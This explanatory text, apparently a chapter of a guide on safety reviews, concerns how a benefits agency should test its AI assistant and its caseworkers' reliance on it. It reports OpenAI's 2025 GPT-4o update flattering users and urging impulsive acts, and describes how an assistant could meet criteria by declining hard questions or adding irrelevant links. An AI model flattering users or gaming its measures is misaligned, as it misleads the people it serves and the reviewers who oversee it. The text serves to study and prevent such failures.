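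The 49 percent figure is also a low bar for other reasons. Gosciak and colleagues chose difficult questions, based on errors that government auditors had found, and the caseworkers said that only about half the questions resembled their daily work. The researchers asked the caseworkers not to use Google or other tools, although they can look things up on the job. The caseworkers also had to know a dozen or more programmes, whereas staff who decide claims for a single agency specialise. The benefits agency should compare its assistant with its own caseworkers on ordinary questions, and let the caseworkers consult the rulebook.

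Even if the assistant and a person score equally, they aren't equivalent, because they may fail at different tasks. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the kinds of task that were harder for people tended to be easier for models (a rank correlation of −0.64 over 19 kinds of task). Supervisors who have learned to catch human mistakes may therefore miss the assistant's.

Of the three, the absolute limit is the best basis for pass or fail, provided that it is based on potential harm. Comparison with a baseline works better as a trigger for investigation, which can begin while the system is still within its limit. Comparison with people helps with the earlier decision of whether to have the assistant at all.

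### Goodhart's law and convenient measures

Even a well-written criterion can lose its value once people work towards it. Under Goodhart's law, a statistical pattern tends to break down when people use it as a means of control. Suppose the agency requires a link to the rulebook in 95 percent of answers. The team can meet this by instructing the assistant to add one to every answer, relevant or not. A link would then no longer show that the search had found the right passage.

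The error rate has a similar weakness, because an assistant that declines every hard question makes fewer mistakes. The agency therefore needs a second criterion for how many eligibility questions the assistant answers. It also needs to decide how to count refusals, since this can affect the result. Kelly and colleagues counted them as failures because they held that models should not refuse harmless basic tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in only 1.6 percent of runs, but counting those refusals as failures lowered its score on the strict measure from 67.4 to 63.0 percent.

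Keeping test questions private and replacing them regularly also helps. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 prompts so that developers could not tune their models to the rest. The agency should replace some of its 50 standard questions every quarter for the same reason. Its random sample is already protected, because nobody knows in advance which answers the specialists will read.

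Participants in NIST's workshops mentioned Goodhart's law together with the streetlight effect, which is searching where data are easy to get instead of where the problem is likely to be. The benefits agency's servers automatically record the response time of all 120,000 conversations, but specialists have to check answers by hand. Without a deliberate effort, the agency's review will mostly cover response times. It helps to list the harms first, then the criteria, and to leave a visible blank beside any serious harm that has no measure.

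### ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

Few companies have described a failed review in as much detail as OpenAI did after withdrawing a ChatGPT update in 2025, though the case is old by the standards of this field. On April 25, the company finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

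According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had passed its checks. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly" off, mostly in its tone and style. OpenAI gave the quantitative results priority over the testers' concerns.

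Goodhart's law explains part of what happened. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals OpenAI used in training. A thumbs-down often points to a bad answer, but people also tend to reward agreement, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from the days after the withdrawal, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The trial with users had much the same weakness, because it relied partly on the same kind of rating, and a measure cannot serve as an independent check on a system trained on it.

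OpenAI also had no criterion for sycophancy. Its published principles explicitly discouraged it, and its researchers were working on related problems, but none of the tests before release measured it. Like "the assistant is accurate", the principle had no measure, threshold or action attached to it. OpenAI did have tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

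The list of changes also mattered, because the update combined several improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic by weakening the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The company published no measurements to support this. It was also assessing its own mistake, although its account was unflattering.

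Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. The promise is sound but difficult to apply. Testers probably have doubts about many updates that turn out to be harmless, though OpenAI does not say how often this happens. If every doubt could stop a release, testers would soon be under pressure to report fewer doubts.

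The benefits agency should investigate a doubt before deciding whether to withdraw the assistant. If two specialists checking the quarter's answers independently note the same worry, for example that the assistant gives way whenever a caseworker disagrees with it, someone reads 50 more conversations to look for that behaviour. The review stays open until they have finished, whatever the error rate.

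## What it means for users to trust a system appropriately

A wrong answer from the benefits assistant costs a family money only if a caseworker acts on it. Before reviewers can judge whether caseworkers act on too many wrong answers, they need to know how much caseworkers should rely on the assistant.

### Trust, reliance, satisfaction and use

In their review *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. The agent can be a person or a machine. Reliance is what the individual then does, such as approving a claim because the assistant said the claimant qualified.

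Trust does not always lead to reliance. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A caseworker may trust the assistant but have no time to open it. Another may distrust it but follow it anyway because thirty claims are waiting. People who doubt their own ability are also more inclined to leave a task to the machine.

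Asking caseworkers how much they trust the assistant is a poor way to learn how they use its answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. For example, people may give a high rating to a system that just agrees with them. Twenty of the experiments used novices, so professionals' ratings might be more informative, but that is not a safe assumption.

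Satisfaction is an even weaker guide, since the users who tried the flattering version of ChatGPT before its release seemed to like it. Frequency of use can also mislead, because it doesn't measure how carefully people rely on the answers. One caseworker might ask ten questions a day and open every linked passage, while another asks one question a month and copies the answer into a decision without checking it.

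### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

These ideas come from research on cockpits, ships and factories. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly, and "disuse" for neglecting it, often after too many false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers automate tasks and managers install the automation without due regard for how it will affect people's performance. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so users are not always at fault.

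Lee and See give an example of each error. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

Trust is calibrated, in Lee and See's terms, when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's ability, and distrust falls short of it. Trust that is calibrated on average can still be wrong for particular tasks, so people also need to distinguish between what a system does well and what it does badly, which Lee and See call functional specificity. Suppose again that 40 of the 400 answers concerned the housing supplement and 19 of those were wrong. A caseworker who expected the assistant to be right 93 percent of the time would be correct about the sample as a whole,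 but the assistant was right on only about half of the housing questions and on 97.5 percent of the others.

They advise designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust." An agency has the wrong target if it measures its assistant's success by how much staff trust it.

### Two definitions of appropriate reliance

Calibrated trust describes what a user believes, but reviewers also need a standard for judging users' behavior. Researchers have two such standards, and the same behavior sometimes meets one but fails the other.

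Under the outcome definition, users rely on a system appropriately if they accept its correct outputs and reject its wrong ones. Accepting a wrong output is overreliance, and rejecting a correct one is underreliance. According to *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), appropriate reliance in this sense is widely regarded as a key indicator of effective interaction between people and AI. The definition is attractive because anyone who has the correct answers can apply it.

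Under the strategy definition, users rely appropriately if they accept an output when they can expect the system to do better than they would, and reject it otherwise. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, proposed the two names and prefer the strategy definition. Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a set of lecture slides, presents the underlying choice as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let Pm be the user's estimate of the probability that the model is right, Ph the user's estimate of being right alone, R the reward for a right decision and L the loss from a wrong one:

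- Relying is worth Pm × R − (1 − Pm) × L.
- Not relying is worth Ph × R − (1 − Ph) × L.

If the gain from a right answer and the loss from a wrong one are the same whether or not the user relies on the model, the user should rely on it whenever it is more likely to be right than they are. Users make this decision badly when they misjudge the model's accuracy, their own accuracy or the stakes.

The housing fault shows how the definitions can lead to different judgments. In the third month, a caseworker asks whether a tenant qualifies for the supplement. The assistant answers yes and links to a passage in the rulebook. The caseworker reads the passage, sees that it supports the answer, and approves the claim, but the passage is outdated. This is overreliance under the outcome definition, but under the strategy definition the caseworker did nothing wrong, because the assistant had a good record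 and the official text seemed to confirm its answer.

Now suppose the agency has warned staff that the assistant's housing answers are out of date. A second caseworker reads the warning but copies a housing answer anyway, and it happens to be right. This counts as appropriate trust under the outcome definition but not under the strategy definition.

Fok and Weld object that the outcome definition can be applied only after the outcome is known. They imagine a person who is right 60 percent of the time and an AI that is right 99.999 percent of the time. When unsure, the person should follow the AI, yet once in 100,000 cases doing so would count as inappropriate under the outcome definition. The definition also doesn't cover what people do after they reject an output. In another example, an AI is right only 10 percent of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. Both have near-perfect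 reliance, but one can solve 80 percent of the problems alone and the other 50 percent, so with the AI's help they get 82 and 55 percent right.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out a contradiction in how researchers have used the outcome definition. In some experiments, people with AI advice did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should have followed the advice more often. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which counts as overreliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and picks the option with the higher expected payoff. This comparison separates following the AI too often or too rarely from following it in the wrong cases. The two errors may need different remedies. Someone who misjudges the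 AI's accuracy may only need to be told the true figure, while someone who follows it in the wrong cases may need better information or a reason to look more closely at each case.

The strategy definition has its own weakness because "what the user could know" is open to interpretation. Fok and Weld list several things a user might take into account, including the system's record, the details of the case and the recommendation. If users consider only the record, they will accept everything from a system that usually beats them and never catch an error. If reviewers assume that users should have considered everything, they can call almost any accepted error unreasonable. Reviewers also can't tell from a log what a caseworker knew.

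The agency needs both definitions. It should count accepted errors by outcome, because a family that can't pay its rent is harmed just as much when the caseworker had good reason to accept the wrong answer. It should then use the strategy definition to decide what to fix. If most caseworkers who accepted a wrong answer had good reason to, the agency has to fix the assistant. If they didn't, it should look at training, the interface and the workload. Training caseworkers to open the link would not have stopped the housing errors, because the link led to the same outdated rule.

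### Why reliance belongs in a safety review

The harm from wrong answers depends on how often users accept them as well as on how often they occur:

accepted errors per 100 outputs = errors per 100 outputs × share of errors that users accept unchecked

Suppose 10 percent of a system's outputs are wrong and users accept 40 percent of those errors without checking. That makes 4 accepted errors per 100 outputs. A new model cuts the error rate to 5 percent, but users now check so little that they accept 90 percent of the errors, or 4.5 per 100 outputs. An accuracy test would show that the error rate had halved, but the people affected by the errors would be slightly worse off. Accepted errors would fall only if users accepted fewer than 80 percent of the new model's errors.

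The figures are invented, but there is evidence that people check reliable systems less. Lee and See describe experiments in which people with several tasks missed failures in highly reliable automation, while people who only had to monitor it caught almost all of them. Researchers got the same result with experienced pilots and with rarer faults. A caseworker with a full day of claims is much more like the people with several tasks. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that a more capable system's errors are harder to detect because its outputs are more convincing.

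Direct evidence about chatbots in everyday use is thinner. Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that it is generally lacking, partly because there aren't good ways to measure overreliance. That is a fair argument for measuring reliance, but it doesn't show how common overreliance is. They also used three language models to label 1,339 reports in a public database of AI incidents, and found that overreliance had made up a sustained share of them over the past decade. The database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so it can show that serious cases exist but not how common they are. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also describes serious cases, with harm to users and bystanders ranging from false legal accusations to death.

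If the benefits agency's system gives 60,000 answers about eligibility a quarter, as assumed earlier, an error rate of 7 percent means 4,200 wrong answers. If caseworkers accept 40 percent of them, 1,680 wrong answers affect a decision. If they accept 90 percent, 3,780 do, though the sample of 400 would look the same in both cases.

Reviewers should also look for underreliance, because the agency can't solve this by urging caseworkers to doubt everything. A caseworker who rejects a correct answer has to decide without it, and the unaided caseworkers in Los Angeles got only 49 percent of their difficult questions right.

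### Hard cases

If a system is better than its user, the user may do best to accept all its advice. In the experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 percent of trials, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Appropriate reliance, judged by outcome, was 61.8 percent when participants saw only the AI's overall advice and 66.9 percent when they also saw separate advice for each type of data, with explanations. The score rose because participants followed the AI more often, not because they became better at telling good advice from bad. A participant who always followed it would have scored 75 percent.

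One test for overreliance listed in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) is whether people accept a system's suggestions more often than the system is right. This test also fails in such cases. Suppose the assistant is right 97 times in 100, and a caseworker who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones rejects three of the 100 at random. The caseworker passes the test because the acceptance rate matches the assistant's accuracy, but on average 2.9 of the three rejected answers will be correct.

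Still, a caseworker who accepts every answer isn't overseeing the assistant. Lee and See would give automation final authority over some time-critical decisions, but few benefits decisions are that urgent. A better solution is to make answers easier to check. Fok and Weld compared 29 experimental results on AI explanations. In all five where the explanation let people verify the answer, people and AI together did better than either alone. In 21 of the others, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they did equally well without the explanation. Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification, so the pattern may look clearer than the evidence supports. The assistant's link to the rulebook lets caseworkers verify its answers in this way, provided the linked passage is current.

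Some writing tasks have no single right answer. Liao's example is a cover letter written with a language model. The job seeker wants it to be persuasive, the employer wants it to be true and open about its origin, and rival applicants want a fair contest. The agency has the same difficulty when caseworkers use the assistant to draft letters to claimants. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging such uses by their results, sometimes days or weeks later. By this test, users overrelied if they used the output and did not achieve what they wanted. This helps, but it considers only the user's aims, and a caseworker who wants to close a case quickly may achieve that with a letter the claimant can't understand. The agency can have specialists check amounts, deadlines and appeal rights, which have right answers. For clarity and tone, it has to decide whose opinion counts, and claimants seem the obvious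 choice.

Checking an answer can also take more time or money than it saves. Let e be the chance that an answer is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the time or money lost by acting on it, and c the time or money the check takes. Checking is worthwhile if e × d × L is greater than c. Suppose 3 percent of answers are wrong, and a check takes two minutes and always works. If a wrong answer about which form to use wastes ten minutes, each unchecked answer wastes 18 seconds on average, much less than the check would take. Relying on an imperfect system is then appropriate even though it will sometimes fail, and Lee and See also recognise this possibility. But if a wrong answer costs a family £500, the average loss per unchecked answer is £15, far more than two minutes of a caseworker's pay.

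The calculation has to include everyone's losses. Raees and Papangelis report that people weigh the effort of thinking against its benefit, and overrely less when a mistake would hurt them, as in an email to their boss. At the benefits agency, the caseworker spends the two minutes on the check, but the family loses the £500 if a mistake is missed. A busy caseworker may prefer to skip the check, so the agency has to allow time for it.

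Finally, some decisions are ones that a person should make, however good the system's advice. Ibrahim and colleagues count undesirable delegation as overreliance, along with accepting wrong outputs. Suppose caseworkers may cancel a debt if repaying it would cause hardship. The agency gives them this discretion so that a human being considers the claimant's circumstances and can answer for the decision. A caseworker who pastes in the facts and adopts the assistant's recommendation has not exercised it. Neither definition of appropriate reliance would catch this if the recommendation was sound. The agency therefore needs a separate list of decisions that staff may not hand over. Private users face similar choices, for example about whether to leave a partner, though there nobody else can write the list. (Emotional reliance on a chatbot is a different problem.)

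Delegation can also weaken the skills people need to check a system's work. Ibrahim and colleagues accept that losing some speed at mental arithmetic matters little, because calculators are reliable and the skill is narrow. Language models are less reliable, and people use them for tasks that need broader skills, such as writing and judgement.

### Why the right amount of reliance depends on the model

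Models differ greatly in how often they guess when they do not know an answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis has a test of factual knowledge that rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Its "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guessed instead of declining, among the questions it did not answer correctly. In autumn 2026, the rate ranged from 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, measured in October, to 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026).

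Suppose two models can each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 20, the first model guesses 4 percent of the time and the second 59 percent, and they otherwise decline to answer. All the guesses are wrong. The first model therefore gives about 81 answers, of which 1 percent are wrong, and the second gives about 92, of which 13 percent are wrong. Accepting an answer unchecked may be reasonable with the first model but careless with the second, even though both can answer the same number of questions correctly.

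Models differ in how much they know, and a model that guesses often isn't necessarily bad. GPT-6.2 Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in the share of questions it answered correctly. A user who can easily check answers might prefer a model that attempts more questions, but a model that declines more often is safer for someone who can't check.

The rate can change greatly between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it fell from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But results from different sources are hard to compare. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra at first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent, which the company soon changed, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). None of these rates applies directly to the benefits assistant, which looks up its answers in a rulebook,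 so the agency has to measure how often its own system answers when it should decline.

Users may be slow to adjust to such changes. Lee and See report that people who first use a system when it is unreliable still trust it less after it improves. Trust also stays higher when a system starts well and then gets worse, which is the more dangerous case. When the developer replaces the model, the agency should tell caseworkers what has changed and measure their reliance again.

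### Is it paternalistic to judge how people rely on AI?

Caseworkers are trained adults whom the agency employs for their judgement. If one decides after a year of use that the assistant is good enough on child benefits, recording this as overreliance can seem presumptuous. The objection is stronger for people who use a chatbot at home and are accountable to no one. The usual remedies can also be a nuisance. Ibrahim and colleagues mention extra clicks and disclaimers, which slow down careful users as well as careless ones.

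In the benefits agency's case, the reply is fairly easy. The claimant bears the loss and did not choose the risk. An employer may also set standards for how its staff check AI answers, as it does for any other part of their job.

The reply is harder to make for private users who risk only their own interests. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is usually unintentional. People who overestimate a chatbot's accuracy haven't chosen to take the extra risk, and telling them the true error rate helps them do what they already wanted to do. But some users know the risk, accept it and bear the consequences themselves. Under the strategy definition, they may not be overrelying, and forcing extra warnings on them would be paternalistic. For such users, a developer should provide information, remove misleading features such as flattery and unjustified confidence, and otherwise leave them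 alone.

A safety review assesses the system, so it needs figures for groups of caseworkers, not for named individuals. If supervisors used the figures to discipline people, caseworkers would soon learn to open every link without reading the linked material.

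## Testing reliance when the right answer is known

To calculate how well a group of caseworkers relies on the assistant, reviewers need three facts about each decision: what the caseworker would have answered alone, what the assistant answered, and what the caseworker finally decided. Ordinary logs rarely show what the caseworker would have answered alone, but reviewers can get all three facts from a test that uses questions benefits specialists have already answered.

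### The two-step test

The caseworker first answers a question alone, then sees the assistant's answer and either keeps the first answer or changes it. Psychologists devised this procedure to study how people take advice from one another. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used a version of it.

The caseworker's first answer, given before seeing the assistant's advice, is necessary because a caseworker who ends up agreeing with the assistant may have agreed all along. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) points out that there is also an ethical difference between AI advice leading someone to abandon the right answer and the person getting it wrong anyway.

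Two simple measures describe how often people follow the AI:

- The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the AI's.
- The switch rate is the share of initial disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer.

Neither takes account of whether the AI was right. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two others:

- Relative AI reliance = cases in which a user who was wrong adopts the AI's right answer ÷ all cases in which the user was wrong at first and the AI was right.
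- Relative self-reliance = cases in which a user who was right resists the AI's wrong answer ÷ all cases in which the user was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Both measures leave out cases where the user and the AI agree from the start, because no one can tell whether the user relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

### An example with 1,000 cases

Suppose caseworkers answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions about eligibility, chosen to be harder than usual. These figures are invented.

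| Who is right at first | Cases | What the caseworkers do | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 650 | Keep their answer | 650 |
| Only the assistant | 250 | Adopt the right advice in 200 | 200 |
| Only the caseworker | 50 | Resist the wrong advice in 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 50 | Keep their answer | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 865 |

Relative AI reliance is 200 out of 250, or 80 percent. Relative self-reliance is 15 out of 50, or 30 percent. Final accuracy is 86.5 percent.

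The caseworkers would have scored 70 percent alone, so the assistant helps them a great deal. But they would have scored 90 percent by accepting all its answers, and 95 percent by choosing the right answer whenever they or the assistant had it. Nobody would reach 95 percent in practice, since some errors have no visible signs. Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker is a more attainable benchmark.

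Schemmer and colleagues give a condition for doing better than the AI alone: people must reject more wrong answers than right ones. Here they reject 15 wrong answers and 50 right ones, so they finish 35 cases behind the assistant. Teaching them to spot its errors would not be enough, because even if they rejected all 50 wrong answers, they would still reject 50 right ones and only match the assistant at 90 percent.

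### Why accuracy can mislead

Now suppose a second office takes the same test. Its caseworkers adopt the right advice in 180 of the 250 cases and resist the wrong advice in 35 of the 50. Their final accuracy is also 86.5 percent, but they adopt 72 percent of the right advice and only 30 percent of the wrong. The first office adopts 80 percent of the right advice and 70 percent of the wrong, so it hardly distinguishes between them.

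The difference matters when the assistant gets worse. Suppose a rule changes, and the assistant is now wrong in 100 of the 650 cases that it and the caseworkers both had right. If the caseworkers adopt and resist advice at the same rates as before, accuracy falls by 7 points in the first office, to 79.5 percent, and by 3 points in the second, to 83.5 percent.

Accuracy can also rise while reliance becomes less appropriate. If the caseworkers in the first office accepted every answer the assistant gave, their accuracy would rise from 86.5 to 90 percent, and a reviewer who looked only at accuracy would record an improvement. But their relative self-reliance would drop to zero, and they would pass on every error the assistant made.

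### What experiments have found

Schemmer and colleagues tried their measures on 200 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews. The AI was normally right 86 percent of the time, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it misjudged half of them. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI's verdict. Relative AI reliance was 38.9 percent in this group and 29.6 percent in the group without these explanations (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was about 70 percent in both groups.

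The explanations therefore made people more willing to take good advice but did not help them resist bad advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found a similar result in 2026 with a modern language model. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three ways of making people more careful. Each of the 400 participants answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, randomly selected to be good or bad, and answered again. One group saw plain advice. A second saw the same advice with a written warning to verify it, and a third saw it with the most uncertain words highlighted. A fourth saw an argument or calculation that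 left them to work out the answer themselves.

The results for the logic questions were:

| Form of advice | Right advice adopted | Wrong advice resisted | Appropriate reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a written warning | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

The ratio is the rate at which people adopt right advice divided by the rate at which they adopt wrong advice. A ratio of 1 means they follow both equally often. The two offices in the invented example would score 1.14 and 2.4.

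Highlighting and withholding the answer both helped people resist wrong advice on the logic questions. People also followed less of the right advice, though that drop was small enough to be chance. The drop was clearer with the beans. When people had to finish the calculation themselves, they resisted harmful advice in 43 percent of cases instead of 15, but used helpful advice in only 67 percent instead of 91.

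The written warning was an exception, as it improved both figures on the logic questions. This is encouraging because a warning costs almost nothing, but the evidence is weak. The improvement in the ratio was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a study that did not correct for its many comparisons, and it did not recur with the beans. Bo and colleagues also suspect that users would learn to ignore a permanent warning. If the benefits agency adds one, it should test both kinds of reliance before the change, just after it, and a few months later.

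*REL-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) tested how an AI's manner affects reliance, in nine studies with 450 participants. In the procedure described in the 2024 preprint, *Rel-A.I* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), participants played a trivia game in which they saw a question and the beginning of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's...", but not the answer. They could rely on the hidden answer, winning a point if it was right and losing one if it was wrong, or say they would look it up later, for no points.

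The published abstract reports that polite openings such as "I'm happy to help!" made the AI seem more competent, and that people then relied on it 30 percent more. In the preprint, however, greetings raised reliance by less than 2 percentage points on average. The 30 percent gap was between participants who differed in how competent they thought the greeting AI was, so it doesn't measure the effect of the greeting itself. Two other findings are more useful to a deployer. People relied more on the same wording when the question was about math than when it was about law, religion or philosophy. They also relied on a moderately confident phrase about 5 points more often when it came from an AI that usually sounded unsure than from one that usually sounded certain.

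These studies measure how much people rely on an AI, but not whether they do so appropriately, because nobody saw the answers. They do show that a change of tone can alter reliance while accuracy stays the same. The agency therefore has reason to repeat the reliance test if it rewrites the assistant's instructions to make it friendlier.

### Conversation and feedback

In most of these experiments, the AI's advice was a fixed text. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) let people discuss the question with the AI, which is closer to how caseworkers use an assistant. Students first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of them with a model that was told to argue for a particular answer. Over the first four conversations, the model was always right, right half the time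 or always wrong. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded students on the fifth question, where it always disagreed with them.

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, the model that had always been right persuaded 95 percent of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61 percent. In the second experiment, 128 other students got no such feedback. The model that had always been right then persuaded students 90 percent of the time, and the one that had been wrong four times persuaded them 89 percent of the time.

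A third experiment repeated this with 420 students, randomly assigned to feedback or no feedback. This time the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence. When the model argued for the wrong answer, 42 percent of students changed their minds, compared with 17 percent when they saw only a one-line message stating the wrong answer.

These rates don't apply directly to the benefits agency, because the students had no rulebook and the model was allowed to make things up to persuade them. But the comparisons within the experiments are relevant to any test of reliance. A test that shows caseworkers only an answer may greatly underestimate how persuasive the assistant is in conversation. Caseworkers also probably won't learn from experience how much to rely on the assistant, because they seldom find out whether an answer was right.

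### How little researchers agree on measures

Raees and Papangelis found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance. Ten of their 22 experiments judged it by whether people ended up following right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, which also considers the person's answer before seeing the advice. The other two judged it by whether the AI's influence on the person was beneficial or harmful. Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 experiments. Thirteen reported overreliance, but only eight reported underreliance.

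Even measures with the same name can differ. In the 1,000 cases above, the caseworkers switched from a right answer to the assistant's wrong one 35 times. There are at least three ways to turn this into a rate of overreliance:

- As a share of the 50 cases in which the caseworker was right and the assistant wrong, it is 70 percent. This is the complement of relative self-reliance.
- As a share of all 300 initial disagreements, the formula that Raees and Papangelis give, it is 11.7 percent.
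- If the 50 cases in which both were wrong also count, as they do when researchers ignore the first answer, caseworkers accepted 85 of the assistant's 100 wrong answers, or 85 percent.

The switch rate has the same problem. Caseworkers changed to the assistant's answer 235 times, which is 78.3 percent of the disagreements. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), an experiment with 50 prediction tasks, defines the rate as a proportion of cases without limiting it to disagreements. Under that definition, the caseworkers' switch rate would be 23.5 percent.

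Answers that are amounts of money need yet another measure. Bo and colleagues used the weight of advice for their bean counts:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a caseworker calculates a weekly payment of £80, the assistant suggests £120 and the caseworker settles on £110, the weight is 0.75. Somebody then has to decide what weight counts as reliance. In the bean experiment, people relied on the advice in 79.7 percent of cases if any movement towards it counted, and in 32.7 percent if they had to adopt it almost completely.

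Because an agency can't resolve these disagreements, it should write down its formulas before the first test, keep using them, and report the raw counts so that others can calculate the rates differently. Before comparing its overreliance rate with a published one, it should check what each is a percentage of.

### Why a questionnaire is not enough

Asking 2,000 caseworkers how far they trust the assistant would be much cheaper than testing their reliance on it, but a rise in trust scores could mean better reliance, worse reliance or both. In the hotel review experiment, explanations changed how people used the advice, while average trust stayed almost the same, at 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them. People who trusted the AI more adopted somewhat more of its right advice but resisted less of its wrong advice.

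People may also follow an AI that they know is unreliable. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students rated the model that was always wrong at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61 percent accepted its last answer, wrong or right. In the second, students noticed that this model made more mistakes than the one that was always right, but followed both equally often.

Stated reliance partly predicts behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who said they relied on an AI were more likely to follow its recommendations (r = 0.425), but this correlation accounts for only about 18 percent of the variation between people. A preference for AI advice may not affect behaviour at all. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), some of the 572 participants discussed with ChatGPT or another person how much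 of a possible £97 prize to give to charity. They preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they gave. That task had no right answer, so it can't be used to measure overreliance.

A short questionnaire is still worth adding to a behavioural test. If caseworkers reject too much good advice, their comments may explain why.

### Running the test every quarter

The benefits agency could pick 40 caseworkers at random each quarter and give each 20 questions, for 800 answers. At four minutes a question, this would take about 53 hours of staff time, roughly half the time the specialists spend checking the quarterly sample.

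The assistant has to be wrong often enough for the test to be informative. With an ordinary error rate of 3 percent, the 800 answers would contain about 24 errors. If caseworkers alone are right 70 percent of the time, only about 17 of those errors would be shown to someone who had started with the right answer. A relative self-reliance of 30 percent would then have a margin of error of about 22 points. If the agency instead plants 5 wrong answers among each caseworker's 20, it gets about 140 such cases and a margin of about 8 points. The real margin is somewhat wider, because answers from the same person or to the same question tend to be similar.

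To measure relative AI reliance, reviewers would use about 180 of the other 600 answers, those in which the caseworker starts wrong and the assistant is right. Bo and colleagues calculated that they needed about 200 answers in each group to detect a sizeable difference in their ratio, so with a panel of 40, reviewers will be able to detect large changes but not small ones.

The agency could run the test like this:

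1. Specialists write 20 questions based on recent claims and agree on the answers. They base the planted errors on mistakes that the assistant has really made, and choose ones that a caseworker could catch by reading the linked passage.
2. Each question comes with a wrong answer for 10 caseworkers and a right answer for the other 30, chosen at random. Otherwise, reviewers could not tell whether people went wrong because the advice was bad or because the question was hard.
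3. Caseworkers answer alone, with the rulebook open as it would be on an ordinary day. They then discuss the question with a test copy of the assistant, which has instructions to defend the planted answer, and answer again.
4. They learn the correct answers after the last question. Earlier feedback would change how they treat the remaining advice.
5. Reviewers calculate both measures for the whole panel. They draw a new panel and write new questions for the next quarter, with the same mix of topics and difficulty.

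The criterion needs two thresholds. For example, caseworkers whose first answer is right must reject at least half of the assistant's wrong answers, and those whose first answer is wrong must adopt at least three-quarters of its right ones. With only the first threshold, the agency could pass by discouraging its staff from relying on the assistant at all. If the panel misses either threshold, the training manager changes the training or the interface and repeats the test within six weeks.

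Final accuracy in the test means little by itself, because a quarter of the answers are deliberately wrong. To estimate accuracy in ordinary work, reviewers can apply the two measures to the usual mix of right and wrong answers, as in the 1,000-case example.

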